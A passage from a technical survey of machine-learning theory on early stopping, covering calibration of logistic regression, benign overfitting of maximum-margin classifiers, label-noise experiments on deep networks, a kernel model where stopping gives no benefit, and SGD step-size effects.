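### The corresponding ridge penalty

The comparator inequality also links early stopping to ridge regularisation. Let $u_\mu$ minimise $\hat R(u) + \tfrac{\mu}{2}\|u\|^2$ with $\mu = 1/(\gamma t)$. Wu and colleagues prove that $\|w_t - u_\mu\| \le \|w_t\|/\sqrt2$ for any smooth convex loss and every $t$. The angle between $w_t$ and $u_\mu$ is therefore at most 45 degrees, and the length of $w_t$ is between 0.585 and 3.415 times that of $u_\mu$.

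These limits are loose, since two linear classifiers 45 degrees apart disagree on a quarter of new examples if the inputs vary equally in all directions. But the risk bounds for the stopped iterate carry over to ridge-penalised logistic regression with little change, so early stopping is not the only way to get good probabilities.

On separable data, both solutions eventually point in the maximum-margin direction, but the distance between them need not shrink as their lengths grow. If the examples that determine the maximum margin span the same space as the whole training set, the distance shrinks to zero when penalties are suitably matched to stopping times. Wu and colleagues construct a two-example dataset that violates this condition, on which the distance goes to infinity, though only as slowly as $\ln\ln\|w_t\|$.

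### Overconfidence at the end of training

If the weights grow without limit while their direction converges, the predicted probability for every new input not exactly on the boundary approaches 0 or 1, although the true probabilities lie strictly in between. Wu and colleagues prove that the population log loss then goes to infinity and that $C(w)$ stays above a positive constant. Both results hold even if the limiting direction is that of $w^*$, so they concern the probabilities and not the accuracy.

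Rescaling the model's scores after training can repair much of this damage. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller et al., 2025) splits the log loss into calibration error, which the best possible remapping of the model's outputs would remove, and refinement error, which would remain. For the copying model with confidence 0.99, the log loss of 1.48 consists of the floor of 0.50, another 0.13 because a copied label carries less information than the photograph, and 0.85 from overconfidence. Temperature scaling, which multiplies all scores by one number fitted on held-out data, would lower the confidence to 0.68 and remove the 0.85. It doesn't change which class the model predicts, so the error rate stays at 0.32.

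The rescaled probabilities are correct only on average, since the true probability for each photograph is 0.8 or 0.2. Rescaling reduces the mean squared difference $C(w)$ from 0.16 at full confidence only to 0.058. The guarantee for the stopped model is stronger because it covers the probability for each input.

For two Gaussian classes with equal covariance, Berta and colleagues show that a model is calibrated when its confidence equals its expertise. Confidence is measured by the length of $w$ after weighting each direction by its variance, and expertise by how well the direction of $w$ agrees with that of the best classifier. Nothing in ordinary training keeps the two equal, but if the model does better than chance, some rescaling of $w$ always removes the calibration error.

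Calibration error and refinement error also reach their minima at different times. When Berta and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, calibration error began to rise while refinement error was still falling, and validation loss was lowest between the two minima. Across two network types and three image datasets, choosing the epoch with the lowest validation loss after temperature scaling generally gave a lower test log loss than choosing by the raw loss and scaling afterwards. The order of the minima can reverse. In their theory of penalised logistic regression, refinement error tends to reach its minimum at a stronger penalty than calibration error when only a few features are informative.

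### Accuracy of classifiers that fit every label

Temperature scaling can't improve a poor direction. Wu and colleagues therefore prove a separate result for the error rate, which ignores the length of the weights. It requires four conditions:

- The signal lies in $k$ directions, after rescaling the inputs to equal variance.
- The true score has a variance between two fixed positive bounds.
- The number of examples is at least a constant times $k \ln k$.
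- The number of input directions lies between two constants times $n \ln n$.

With high probability, every linear classifier that fits all the training labels then has an excess error rate of at least a constant divided by $\sqrt{\ln n}$. Halving this bound requires raising $n$ to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion. An interpolating classifier thus needs exponentially many examples to reach a small excess error, while GD stopped at the oracle time can do so with polynomially many. The constant is unspecified, so the theorem doesn't give a numerical bound for any particular dataset. It also doesn't apply if the number of directions is far larger than $n \ln n$.

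Buna and colleagues remove the condition that the signal lies in a few directions, for a different model of the data. Each input is one of two class centres, $\nu$ or $-\nu$, plus Gaussian noise with covariance $\Sigma$, and each label is flipped with probability $p$. Their proof shows why fitting the labels tilts the classifier:

1. Rescale the inputs to equal variance, and split any interpolating classifier into a part along the signal and a part in the remaining directions.
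2. Because of the noise, the signal part alone gives a constant fraction of the training examples a clearly negative margin.
3. The other part has to correct all of these. A unit vector in the remaining directions can raise the worst of their margins by at most about $\sqrt{d/n}$.
4. Its length must therefore be at least a constant times $\sqrt{n/d}$ relative to the signal part, and it adds that much random variation to the scores of new inputs.

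The resulting excess error rate is at least of order $(1-2p)\,n/d$, similar to the error added by fitting noise in a flat tail in linear regression. When $d$ is about $n \ln n$, this is of order $1/\ln n$. This bound is weaker than $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$, but it still implies that reaching a small excess error takes exponentially many examples, and it applies to the hard signals that determine the best possible rate.

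### Stopping by the length of the weights

In the model of Buna and colleagues, the best classifier is linear with weights $w^* = \Sigma^{-1}\nu$. Their stopping rule is

$$\tau = \min\{t \ge 1 : \|w_t\| \ge 4\|w^*\|\}.$$

The factor of 4 comes from the comparator inequality. Among linear models, the one with the lowest population log loss has weights $\rho w^*$ with $0 < \rho \le 2$. If the training loss at $\tau$ were higher than that of $\rho w^*$, the inequality would imply that $w_\tau$ is within a distance $\|\rho w^*\|$ of $\rho w^*$. The length of $w_\tau$ would then be below $2\|\rho w^*\| \le 4\|w^*\|$, which contradicts the definition of $\tau$. So the training loss at $\tau$ is no higher than that of $\rho w^*$, and because each step moves the weights by at most 1, the length of $w_\tau$ is at most $4\|w^*\| + 1$.

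At this stopping time, the excess error rate is of the smallest order that any method can guarantee over a class of signals of bounded length. The result applies to spectra that decay quickly and without large gaps. The rate is the value $\eta$ at which the number of eigenvalues above $\eta$ equals $n\eta$. If the eigenvalues are $i^{-2}$, then $\eta^{-1/2}$ of them are above $\eta$, so $\eta = n^{-2/3}$. More generally, the rate is $n^{-2a/(2a+1)}$ for eigenvalues $i^{-2a}$, and $(\ln n)/n$ for exponentially decaying ones. As $n$ grows from a thousand examples to a million, $n^{-2/3}$ falls by a factor of 100, while the bound of order $1/\ln n$ for interpolating classifiers only halves.

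Buna and colleagues obtain these rates by comparing the model with the best linear model and showing that the excess error rate is at most proportional to the remaining excess log loss. A general conversion from log loss to error rate would not have given them, because it involves a square root and compares the model with the best predictor of any form. With flipped labels, the true probabilities stay between $p$ and $1-p$, so no linear score can reproduce them and the excess log loss relative to that predictor never reaches zero. Stopped GD can therefore be nearly optimal in accuracy in this model even though its probabilities are not exactly right.

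In the simulations with $n = 972$, $d = 3{,}888$ and $p = 0.1$, the late rise in excess error occurred under both a polynomial spectrum ($i^{-2}$) and an exponential one ($e^{-0.12i}$). As Buna and colleagues increased the sample size, the excess error at $\tau$ closely followed the predicted rates. But computing $\tau$ requires knowing the true weights, as does the rule of Wu and colleagues. Rules that use only the data are better understood for regression, where training and evaluation use the same loss.

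### Where maximum-margin classifiers remain accurate

With many more directions than $n \ln n$, the cost of fitting flipped labels can vanish. Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, study a broader version of the same mixture model. When the noise has variance 1 in every direction, the excess error rate of the maximum-margin classifier is at most a constant times

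$$\frac{1}{(1-2p)^2}\left(\frac{pn}{d} + \frac{1}{\|\nu\|^2} + \frac{d}{n\|\nu\|^4}\right).$$

The first term comes from the flipped labels. Moving the class centres further apart doesn't reduce it, and a matching lower bound confirms that this is not an artefact of the proof. For Gaussian noise and $d$ much larger than $n^2$, overfitting is benign exactly when $\|\nu\|$ is much larger than $(d/n)^{1/4}$. With 1,000 examples and ten million dimensions, each centre would have to be much more than 10 noise standard deviations from the origin.

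In such high dimensions, the maximum-margin classifier is the minimum-norm least-squares solution, so it fits flipped labels as linear regression with a long tail fits noise. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* (2023) describes the classifier's weights as roughly $\nu$ plus a sum of the individual noise parts. If the centres are too far apart relative to $d/n$, this combination no longer fits the flipped labels.

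Benign overfitting can also occur when the variances are unequal. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) proves this for a small constant share of flipped labels when a few directions have large variance and the rest form a long, flat tail. According to *Universality of max-margin classifiers* (2023), the excess error is small if the eigenvalues decay slowly and the small directions contain little signal. Adding an intercept to the classifier makes the known conditions stricter, especially under label noise, though *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) finds no change in the threshold when the noise has equal variance in all directions. The spectra in these results are very different from the rapidly decaying ones for which Buna and colleagues proved stopped GD optimal.

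All of these results concern accuracy. If labels are flipped with probability 0.2, a maximum-margin classifier that overfits benignly is wrong on about 20% of new labels, yet GD still drives its confidence in each prediction towards 1.

Even when overfitting is benign, an earlier iterate could be more accurate. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found a case where no earlier iterate is, for kernel machines trained with squared loss when a fixed share of the labels is random. In high dimensions with $n$ proportional to $d$, the kernel splits into a linear part, which learns the rule, and a second part, which affects only the training points and lets the model fit random labels. Their formulas imply that on new inputs the interpolating solution equals ridge regression on the linear part, with a penalty equal to the ratio of the second part to the first. If this ratio is too small, training should stop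 early. If it is too large, the error falls until interpolation but ends higher than necessary. At the boundary between these two cases, which is a ratio of about 1.45 when a fifth of the labels are random, interpolation gives a lower error than any stopping time with any kernel in the family.

### Shallow networks and one-dimensional inputs

Most of these theorems are about linear classifiers, but *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent* (Ji, Li and Telgarsky, 2021) proves one for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and only the first layer's weights trained. The inputs must be bounded, but the label probabilities can depend on them in any way. As the number of examples, the width and the training time grow together, the logistic loss and error rate approach the lowest values any predictor can reach, and the predicted probabilities approach the true ones.

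The stopping time can be chosen without knowing the data distribution. The user picks a number $\xi$ between 0 and 1, trains on $n$ examples for $n^{1-\xi}/8$ steps and keeps the iterate with the lowest training loss. But the required width is $n^{40(1-\xi)/3}$. With $\xi = 1/2$ and 1,000 examples, that means about four steps on a network with $10^{20}$ hidden units, so the theorem is not a practical guide to when to stop. Training also ends so early that the network still behaves almost like a linear model on the features it had at initialization.

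Ji and colleagues found a simple case in which interpolation fails, though they did not show that stopping is necessary for these networks. Suppose the input is a single number, and a classifier fits every label and never changes its prediction between two neighbouring examples with the same label. If the labels are noisy, its error rate stays above the Bayes risk by some constant, however many examples there are. If each label is flipped with probability 0.2, both neighbours are mislabelled 4% of the time, and the classifier then predicts the wrong class everywhere between them. Its error on the true classes is therefore at least 0.04, and its excess risk on noisy labels is at least 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.024.

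The nearest-neighbour rule is one such classifier. A vote among a number of neighbours that grows like $\ln n$ avoids the problem because it does not interpolate. The argument depends on wrongly labelled points being next to each other on a line, and Ji and colleagues leave open whether interpolating networks can do well when the input has more than one dimension.

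## Whether deep networks need to be stopped early

Results for linear classifiers and kernel machines may not carry over to deep networks, because a deep network changes its representation of the inputs as it learns, while those models keep theirs fixed. Most theory for networks with one hidden layer favours stopping early. The main evidence against stopping early comes from experiments on deeper networks, which Boncoraglio and Zdeborová released in October 2026.

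### Shared patterns before individual labels

The usual argument for stopping early depends on the order in which networks learn. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network for one epoch from each of 100 random starting points and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real images, the network classified many examples correctly almost every time and others incorrectly almost every time. When random pixels replaced the images, error rates varied between examples no more than chance would predict. If the network had only memorised the real images, they would all have been equally hard to learn, so it must have been using patterns that some images fit better than others.

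In *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) trained a four-layer network with 4.8 million weights on 50,000 MNIST digits, giving up to half of the digits random labels. When they stopped training early, the network's predictions matched the true labels of nearly all the training digits, even with half of the labels randomised. After 200 epochs, it had fitted almost all the random labels and its test accuracy had dropped.

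Even if a network learns the shared pattern before the noise, it needs to be stopped early only if fitting the noise makes its predictions worse. A network could fit the noise without this harm, as linear regression does when the tail of the spectrum is long enough.

### Guarantees for stopped shallow networks

Li and colleagues also proved that early stopping works in a simplified setting. The inputs form tight clusters, and all points in a cluster belong to the same class. Each class's label is a number between −1 and 1, and the labels of any two classes differ by at least $\delta$. Up to a fraction $\rho$ of the labels in each cluster may be wrong. The network has a single hidden layer, which is trained by GD on the squared loss.

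If $\rho \le \delta/8$, there is a stopping time at which the network's output is closer to the true label than to any other for every training input, including the mislabelled ones, and for every new input from the clusters. With two classes labelled −1 and 1, $\delta$ is 2, so this condition allows up to one wrong label in four. With ten evenly spaced labels, $\delta$ is 2/9 and the condition allows only one in 36, because all ten classes share a single numerical output.

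The proof splits the training error into the network's error relative to the true labels and the noise in the given labels. It then examines the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. When the inputs are clustered, the Jacobian has only a few large singular values. The error relative to the true labels lies in the directions with large singular values, so gradient descent removes it within a few steps. The label noise lies mostly in directions with small singular values, which gradient descent fits slowly, as it does in linear regression. Real images show a similar structure. For 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes and cars, only 10 to 20 of the Jacobian's singular values exceeded a tenth of the largest.

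To fit a wrong label, the network must give very different outputs to two inputs that are close together. If the inputs are a distance $\varepsilon_0$ apart and their labels differ by $\delta$, the weights have to move at least a constant times $\delta/\varepsilon_0$ from their starting values. This explains why fitting noise takes a long time, but Li and colleagues don't prove that the resulting network predicts badly. Their result also requires the inputs to form very tight clusters, which is a strong assumption for photographs.

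Kuzborskij and Szepesvári (2021), in *Nonparametric Regression with Shallow Overparameterized Neural Networks Trained by GD*, prove a guarantee for noisy numerical targets. They assume that the target function has a limited slope and is smooth in a sense that suits the network, with $r > 1/2$ measuring the degree of smoothness. Gradient descent with step size 1 follows the stopping rule of Yao and colleagues, which here never gives more than about $n^{1/3}$ steps for $n$ examples, or 100 for a million. For large enough $r$, the excess risk falls like $n^{-2/(d+2)}$, the best rate that any method can guarantee for functions of $d$ inputs with limited slope. This rate is slow when there are many inputs. With ten inputs and a million examples, it is 0.1 up to a constant.

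The stopping time depends on $r$, which is unknown in practice, so Kuzborskij and Szepesvári suggest choosing it with a validation set. The network must also be extremely wide, with a number of hidden units that grows roughly like $n^4$. Without noise, the same kind of network reaches the optimal rate even if training never stops.

To show that interpolation can be harmful, Kuzborskij and Szepesvári rely on an earlier result by Köhler and Krzyżak. For every large enough sample size, there is a distribution with noise variance 1/4 on which a network trained to almost zero loss has an excess risk above some fixed constant. The inputs in these distributions take only isolated values, and the distribution may change with the sample size. The result therefore rules out a universal guarantee for interpolating networks, but not good performance on ordinary continuous inputs.

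### How a wide two-layer network overfits

Many guarantees for stopped networks, including the one by Ji and colleagues, cover only the early part of training, when the network still behaves much like a kernel machine. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, follow training all the way to interpolation. Their network has $m$ hidden units:

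$$f(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\,\sigma(w_i^\top x).$$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, each $w_i$ has length 1, and gradient flow on the squared loss trains both layers. The inputs are Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, but the target $y = \varphi(u^\top x) + \varepsilon$ depends on only one direction, $u$. Learning a feature here means turning the hidden units towards $u$, which the network must do to predict well. The number of examples is a fixed fraction of the number of weights, for example 30%.

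If the output weights $a_i$ start at a size that doesn't depend on $m$, training has three phases. Time is measured in units that make the early learning speed independent of the width.

| Time | Hidden units | Training error | Test error | Average size of $a_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | Turn towards $u$ | Falls | Falls equally | Order 1 |
| Between 1 and $m$ | Stay close to $u$ | Falls slowly | Roughly constant | Between 1 and $\sqrt m$ |
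| Order $m$ and later | Turn away from $u$ | Goes to zero | Rises | Order $\sqrt m$ |

The long delay comes from the output weights. A network of this kind can match random noise at $n$ inputs only if the average size of its output weights is at least of order $\sqrt{n/d}$, which is of order $\sqrt m$ here. Once the network has learned the feature, these weights grow by only about $1/m$ per unit of time, so they don't change much until a time of order $m$.

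Montanari and Urbani call the loss of the direction $u$ "feature unlearning". With output weights of order $\sqrt m$, a slight tilt of the hidden units towards $u$ is enough to reproduce the linear part of the target, but the nonlinear part disappears from the predictions. In one of their examples, the early phase brings the expected squared error down to the noise variance of 0.09, the lowest value possible. Their formula gives an error of at least 0.257 at the end of training, nearly three times as high.

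The best time to stop is therefore after the network has learned the feature and before training time reaches order $m$. This window grows with $m$, so a network a hundred times as wide begins to overfit about a hundred times later. But the theory keeps the ratio of examples to weights fixed, so the wider network also has a hundred times as much data, and the result doesn't imply that widening a network on the same dataset delays overfitting.

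The starting weights matter as much as the stopping time. If the output weights start at order $\sqrt m$, the network skips most or all of the feature learning, and its test error gets no lower than that of the best linear predictor at any stopping time.

Most of these results come from a statistical physics method that replaces the network's errors with Gaussian random functions. In simulations, real two-layer networks trained with SGD followed the predicted curves closely. Montanari and Urbani rigorously prove only a much weaker result. Their bound on the generalisation gap grows like $t^2/\sqrt m$, so it excludes overfitting only before a time of order $m^{1/4}$. For a width of 10,000, this time is about 10, compared with the predicted 10,000.

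*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar sequence for classification with the logistic loss. Each input to its two-layer convolutional network has one patch containing the class signal and another containing only Gaussian noise. At the end of the first stage, the network assigns every training example to its true class, including the mislabelled ones. Later it fits some of the wrong labels by memorising those examples' noise patches, and the test error is then at least half the rate of flipped labels, or at least 10% when 20% are flipped.

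This lower bound depends on an unusual test distribution. The noise patch in each test input is a copy of one from the training set, plus some fresh noise, to represent misleading features that recur in new data. Entirely new noise would probably do much less harm, because the theorem requires more than $n^2$ dimensions, where a new noise patch is nearly perpendicular to all those in the training set.

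### Random labels on photographs of cars

To see whether larger networks also get worse when they fit unpredictable labels, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová compared six kinds of network on their 2,800 cats, 2,800 dogs and 1,400 randomly labelled cars:

- a convolutional network with frozen random features, in which only the output layer learns
- a two-layer convolutional network
- convolutional networks with four and six layers
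- two residual networks, with nominal depths of 16 and 28 layers.

Each network came in three sizes, with about 1, 10 and 100 trained parameters per image. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová trained the networks with trainable features for 1,500 epochs on the squared loss, without data augmentation or weight decay. For each network and size, they averaged about 30 runs from different random starts. They tracked the error on 2,000 new images of cats and dogs, and the share of car images in the training set whose random label the network had not yet matched.

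The late rise in test error appeared with frozen features and in the smaller or shallower networks, but hardly at all in the larger deep networks, whose lowest test error came after they had matched every car's label. Their squared training loss was still positive and slowly falling after 1,500 epochs, so the experiment doesn't rule out a later rise in test error, or a later rise followed by another fall (epoch-wise double descent). It does show that these networks fitted the random labels without losing much accuracy on new images. The delay that Montanari and Urbani describe can't explain this, because in their theory test error rises while the network is fitting the noise.

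### Other training methods and other noise

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová repeated the experiment with a more common training setup that used cross-entropy loss, random image crops and flips, and a decaying learning rate. They trained five deep architectures with about 2.7 million parameters each on 6,144 images, mostly for 2,000 epochs. In all five, the test error levelled off after the network had fitted the cars, while the training loss kept falling.

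Changing the optimiser made little difference to the comparison between architectures. Deep networks with about 450 parameters per image kept a small gap between their final and lowest test errors when the learning rate was halved, batches were enlarged from 128 images to 1,024, momentum was removed, or SGD was replaced with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. For one residual network, varying the training set from 1,536 to 9,216 images and the share of randomly labelled cars from zero to 80% changed the height of the plateau considerably, but the error stayed close to its lowest value until the end of training.

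A network can learn to treat cars differently from cats and dogs, and so memorise their noisy labels without affecting its predictions on the test images. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore also ran the experiment with 1,400 randomly labelled cats and dogs in place of the cars. About half of these labels were correct by chance, so 10% of all training labels were wrong. A model that copies the label of the nearest training image would misclassify at least about 10% of new images.

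With about 10 or 100 parameters per image, the deeper networks again reached their lowest average test error after fitting the random labels. The error then rose less than for the two-layer network and the frozen features, though some of the deep networks still ended visibly above their lowest error. With cross-entropy and data augmentation, all five architectures stayed close to their lowest error. Deep networks can therefore fit a moderate number of wrong labels without much harm, even when the noise is in the same classes as the test images.

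### A kernel model with no benefit from stopping

The kernel machines of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, some of which predict best at interpolation, make it possible to calculate when stopping helps. The inputs are random points on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, a linear rule determines the true classes, and a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels are coin tosses. In high dimensions, the kernel matrix of the training inputs is approximately

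$$K \approx \mu_1^2\,\frac{XX^\top}{d} + \mu_\star^2 I,$$

apart from a constant that doesn't affect the result. The first term is the part that learns the rule, and the second is the part that fits the random labels. The ratio $b = \mu_\star^2/\mu_1^2$ is the kernel's built-in ridge penalty.

Stopping early helps if this built-in penalty is smaller than the ideal one. The ideal value follows from how well a linear score can predict the labels:

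1. Let $g$ be the true rule's score for an input, scaled to variance 1. The best prediction of the label that is proportional to $g$ is $a g$, with $a = (1-\varepsilon)\sqrt{2/\pi}$.
2. The labels have variance 1. The prediction accounts for $a^2$ of it, and the remaining $1-a^2$ acts as noise.
3. The signal is spread evenly over the directions, so the ideal penalty is proportional to the ratio of noise to signal. In the units of $b$ it is

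$$b_c = \frac{1-a^2}{a^2} = \frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1.$$

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová write the condition for stopping as $\mu_1 > c(\varepsilon)\,\mu_\star$, where $c(\varepsilon) = 1/\sqrt{b_c}$. With 10% random labels, of which half are wrong, $b_c = \pi/1.62 - 1 = 0.94$ and $c = 1.03$, so the two parts of the kernel are almost equally strong at the boundary.

Kernels with $b < b_c$ need early stopping. When $b > b_c$, the test error keeps falling until interpolation, and the interpolating endpoint at $b = b_c$ is the best in the whole family. More noise raises $b_c$, so more kernels benefit from early stopping. The table applies the formula to two Gaussian kernels, $e^{-\eta(1 - x^\top x'/d)}$, for which $b = (e^\eta - 1 - \eta)/\eta$. The kernel with $\eta = 2$ is narrower and has a stronger noise-fitting part.

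| Random labels | Wrong labels | Boundary $b_c$ | Does stopping help for $\eta = 1$ ($b = 0.72$)? | For $\eta = 2$ ($b = 2.19$)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.57 | No | No |
| 10% | 5% | 0.94 | Yes | No |
| 20% | 10% | 1.45 | Yes | No |
| 40% | 20% | 3.36 | Yes | Yes |
| 80% | 40% | 38.3 | Yes | Yes |

The boundary is above zero even without random labels, because a linear score cannot reproduce labels of exactly −1 and 1, and the mismatch acts as noise under the squared loss.

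The number of examples per dimension and the size of the initial weights affect the timing but not the boundary. If the initial weights are large, the model can fit nearly all the random labels well before it has finished learning the rule. In other cases, the best stopping time comes while many random labels are still unfitted, so reaching 100% training accuracy is not a reliable signal to stop.

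### The size of the benefit

Even where early stopping helps, it may not help much. For a kernel with $b = 1.89$, it has no benefit until 26% of the labels are random. Above that level, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's map of the benefit has contours at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 percentage points of test error. On a test set of 2,000 images, 0.4 points is eight images, so an experiment could easily miss the benefit.

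Early stopping helps much more for kernels further from the boundary. For a kernel with $b = 0.01$, trained from zero initial weights on 20% random labels with as many examples as dimensions, the same formulas give a test error of 39% at interpolation and 31% at the best stopping time. The noise-fitting part of this kernel is so weak that the model has to fit the random labels through the directions that also determine its predictions for new inputs.

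A ridge penalty can do slightly better than stopping. If $b$ is below the boundary, an explicit penalty can make up the difference $b_c - b$, and the fully trained model then reaches the lowest error possible in the family. No finite stopping time achieves this, because the spectral filter of gradient flow never has exactly the ideal shape. In the example with $b = 0.01$, however, the best stopping time comes within about 0.02 percentage points of that minimum.

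This ranking depends on the assumption that the signal has no preferred direction. If the signal lies mainly in directions where the inputs vary most, gradient descent can have a much lower error than ridge regression, as Wu and colleagues proved for linear regression. The boundary may also move in that case.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also trained Gaussian kernels of several widths on 3,072 real images of cats, dogs and randomly labelled cars. Early stopping clearly helped some kernels and hardly helped others. The kernels it hardly helped were not necessarily the most accurate, so a flat test curve doesn't show that a model is accurate.

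### Where the evidence conflicts

Theory and experiment agree that fitting noise can harm shallow networks. The theorems that predict this harm concern networks with one hidden layer or a similar two-layer design, and Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's two-layer network got worse late in training.

The evidence on whether deep networks need early stopping is mixed. The four-layer network of Li and colleagues lost accuracy when it fitted random labels, as did the residual networks that Wen and colleagues trained on flipped labels. On several tasks, the networks of Mallinar and colleagues ended training with error rates on clean labels close to the share of flipped labels. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová saw little harm late in training. Network size relative to the dataset can't fully explain the difference, because they used about 100 weights per example, while Li and colleagues used 96 per image and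 a standard ResNet-18 has more than 200 per CIFAR-10 image.

The amount and placement of the noise may explain more of the difference. When Boncoraglio and Zdeborová put random labels on cats and dogs, only 10% of the training labels were wrong. They tested heavier noise only on cars, which never appeared in the test set. Wen and colleagues flipped up to 60% of the labels across all ten classes, and their networks lost more accuracy at higher noise levels. Li and colleagues randomised up to half of the labels. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová hypothesise that large, deep image classifiers with good test performance don't benefit from stopping early even under extensive label noise. Their experiments support this for moderate noise but don't test it for heavy noise within the classes in the test set.

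The result doesn't extend to all flexible models either. Nikolaou trained boosted decision trees, which add one small tree at a time to correct the remaining errors, on 1,024 examples with 20% label noise. Stopping early and shrinking each tree's contribution gave a fifth of the excess risk of 200 rounds of ordinary boosting. Some of that improvement may have come from the shrinking. But stopping also helped on four real datasets with 20% added noise. Without added noise, it still helped on the two whose original labels were noisy, but not on the two with nearly clean labels.

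Whether to stop early also depends on the metric. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová trained networks with squared loss and with cross-entropy, but measured only classification error on test images. In their cross-entropy runs, the training loss kept falling after the networks had fitted every random label. The networks were therefore becoming more confident, which can raise the log loss on new images. If the predicted probabilities matter, a flat error curve is not enough reason to train to the end without rescaling the outputs.

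The same caution applies to numerical targets, where even a small disturbance from fitted noise changes the prediction. Montanari and Urbani's results concern squared error, and the networks of Mallinar and colleagues also got worse on noisy numerical targets. There is no comparable evidence that deep networks can fit noisy numerical targets without their predictions suffering.

### What the kernel model leaves unexplained

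The kernel model proves that fitting random labels need not make predictions worse, but it doesn't explain why large deep networks behave this way. Its kernel is fixed before training, whereas a network learns its representation from the data, including the random labels. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová leave open how depth, size and feature learning could produce a similar balance between learning the rule and fitting the random labels.

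One difficulty is that the boundary depends on the noise level. A fixed kernel needs a ratio of at least 38 to avoid late harm with 80% random labels, far more than the ideal of 0.94 for 10%. Yet the same residual network kept its plateau over the whole range of noise levels. Either the network adapts its representation to the amount of noise, or it keeps the cars' labels separate from what it learns about cats and dogs. The kernel model cannot represent this separation because its random labels fall on the same kind of input as its other labels.

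Experiments suggest two ways a network might fit noise without disturbing what else it has learned. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) describes work that found "benign memorization", in which depth largely protected the shared features in earlier layers because only the last layers stored noisy labels. Arpit and colleagues proposed that spare capacity has a similar effect. On MNIST, they found that networks needed more hidden units to reach their best validation performance when the training set included noise, presumably because the extra units could fit the noise without disturbing the rest. On CIFAR-10, they found the same for random images but not for random labels, so capacity alone is unlikely to be the full explanation.

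## Step size, batch size and number of passes under SGD

Most of the results for linear models assume gradient descent on the full training set, but practitioners train most networks with SGD, whose small batches add random error to every step. The number of passes through the data also matters under SGD, because the first pass differs from all later ones.

### Fresh and repeated examples

In the first pass, the current weights $w_t$ don't yet depend on the next example. For linear regression with squared loss, the average gradient over possible next examples is therefore

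$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[x(x^\top w_t - y)\bigr] = \Sigma\,(w_t - w^*),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the data covariance. This is the gradient of half the population risk, so each step is a noisy but unbiased step on the population risk. The loss on each example just before SGD uses it is also an unbiased estimate of the population risk at that moment. A training curve recorded in this way shows no generalisation gap.

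From the second pass on, the weights contain some of each example's noise. Suppose the inputs have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular, as in a long flat tail, and the targets are pure noise with variance $\sigma^2$. A step of size 0.1 removes 10% of an example's residual, the difference between its prediction and its target, and steps on other examples hardly change that residual. The average squared residual is $\sigma^2$ in the first pass, $0.81\sigma^2$ in the second and $0.15\sigma^2$ in the tenth. Predictions for new examples don't improve, because SGD is only fitting the same noise more closely.

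### Gradient noise that depends on the residual

With squared loss, the SGD step on example $i$ is $-\eta\, r_i x_i$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $r_i$ the residual. Small residuals therefore make the steps small and similar across examples. Near the true weights, the residuals are about as large as the noise, and the random part of a step has covariance of about $\eta^2\sigma^2\Sigma/B$ for batches of $B$ examples. When the model interpolates, all residuals are zero and the random part disappears.

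Zou, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Bounds of Multi-Pass SGD for Least Squares in the Interpolation Regime*, express this in one equation. If $\hat w$ is the interpolating solution that training converges to, a step on example $i$ gives

$$w_{t+1} - \hat w = (I - \eta\, x_i x_i^\top)(w_t - \hat w).$$

Once SGD reaches $\hat w$, it stays there whichever example comes next.

SGD steps stay noisy when each uses a fresh example, because no model can predict the noise in a new target. Suppose SGD estimates a constant temperature from a stream of thermometer readings with noise variance $\sigma^2 = 4$, taking one step of size $\eta$ per reading. The expected squared error of the estimate settles at $\eta\sigma^2/(2-\eta)$, which is 0.21 for a step size of 0.1 and 0.10 for 0.05. Further readings don't reduce this error unless the step size shrinks. Repeating a fixed set of readings wouldn't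 remove the fluctuation, because a single weight can't match them all. An overparametrised model can match every target in a fixed training set, so SGD with a constant step size converges when it makes repeated passes over that set.

The logistic loss behaves similarly, with the residual being the difference between the label and the predicted probability. If one label in five is flipped and the classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.8, the mean squared residual is 0.16. If the classifier gives every training label a probability of 0.99, the mean falls to 0.0001. Small residuals on noisy data therefore suggest that the model has fitted the noise, and the discrepancy rule for stopping is based on the same idea.

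### Step size and excess risk after one pass

For a single pass through $n$ examples, Wu and colleagues give a bound that applies when SGD halves its step size every $N = n/\ln n$ steps. If $\eta$ is the initial step size, the excess risk is, up to constant factors,

$$\text{remaining signal} + \frac{\sigma^2 D}{N}, \qquad D = k + (\eta N)^2\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2.$$

Here $k$ is the number of eigenvalues above roughly $1/(\eta N)$. The bound requires $\eta$ to be at most a quarter of the inverse of the total variance. It is tight only if the signal is not much stronger than the noise.

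The product $\eta N$ corresponds to training time in GD. Each of the $k$ directions above the threshold counts fully towards $D$. A direction below it counts as the square of the fraction SGD has fitted, which is about $\eta N\lambda_i$. A smaller step size raises the threshold, so fewer directions count fully.

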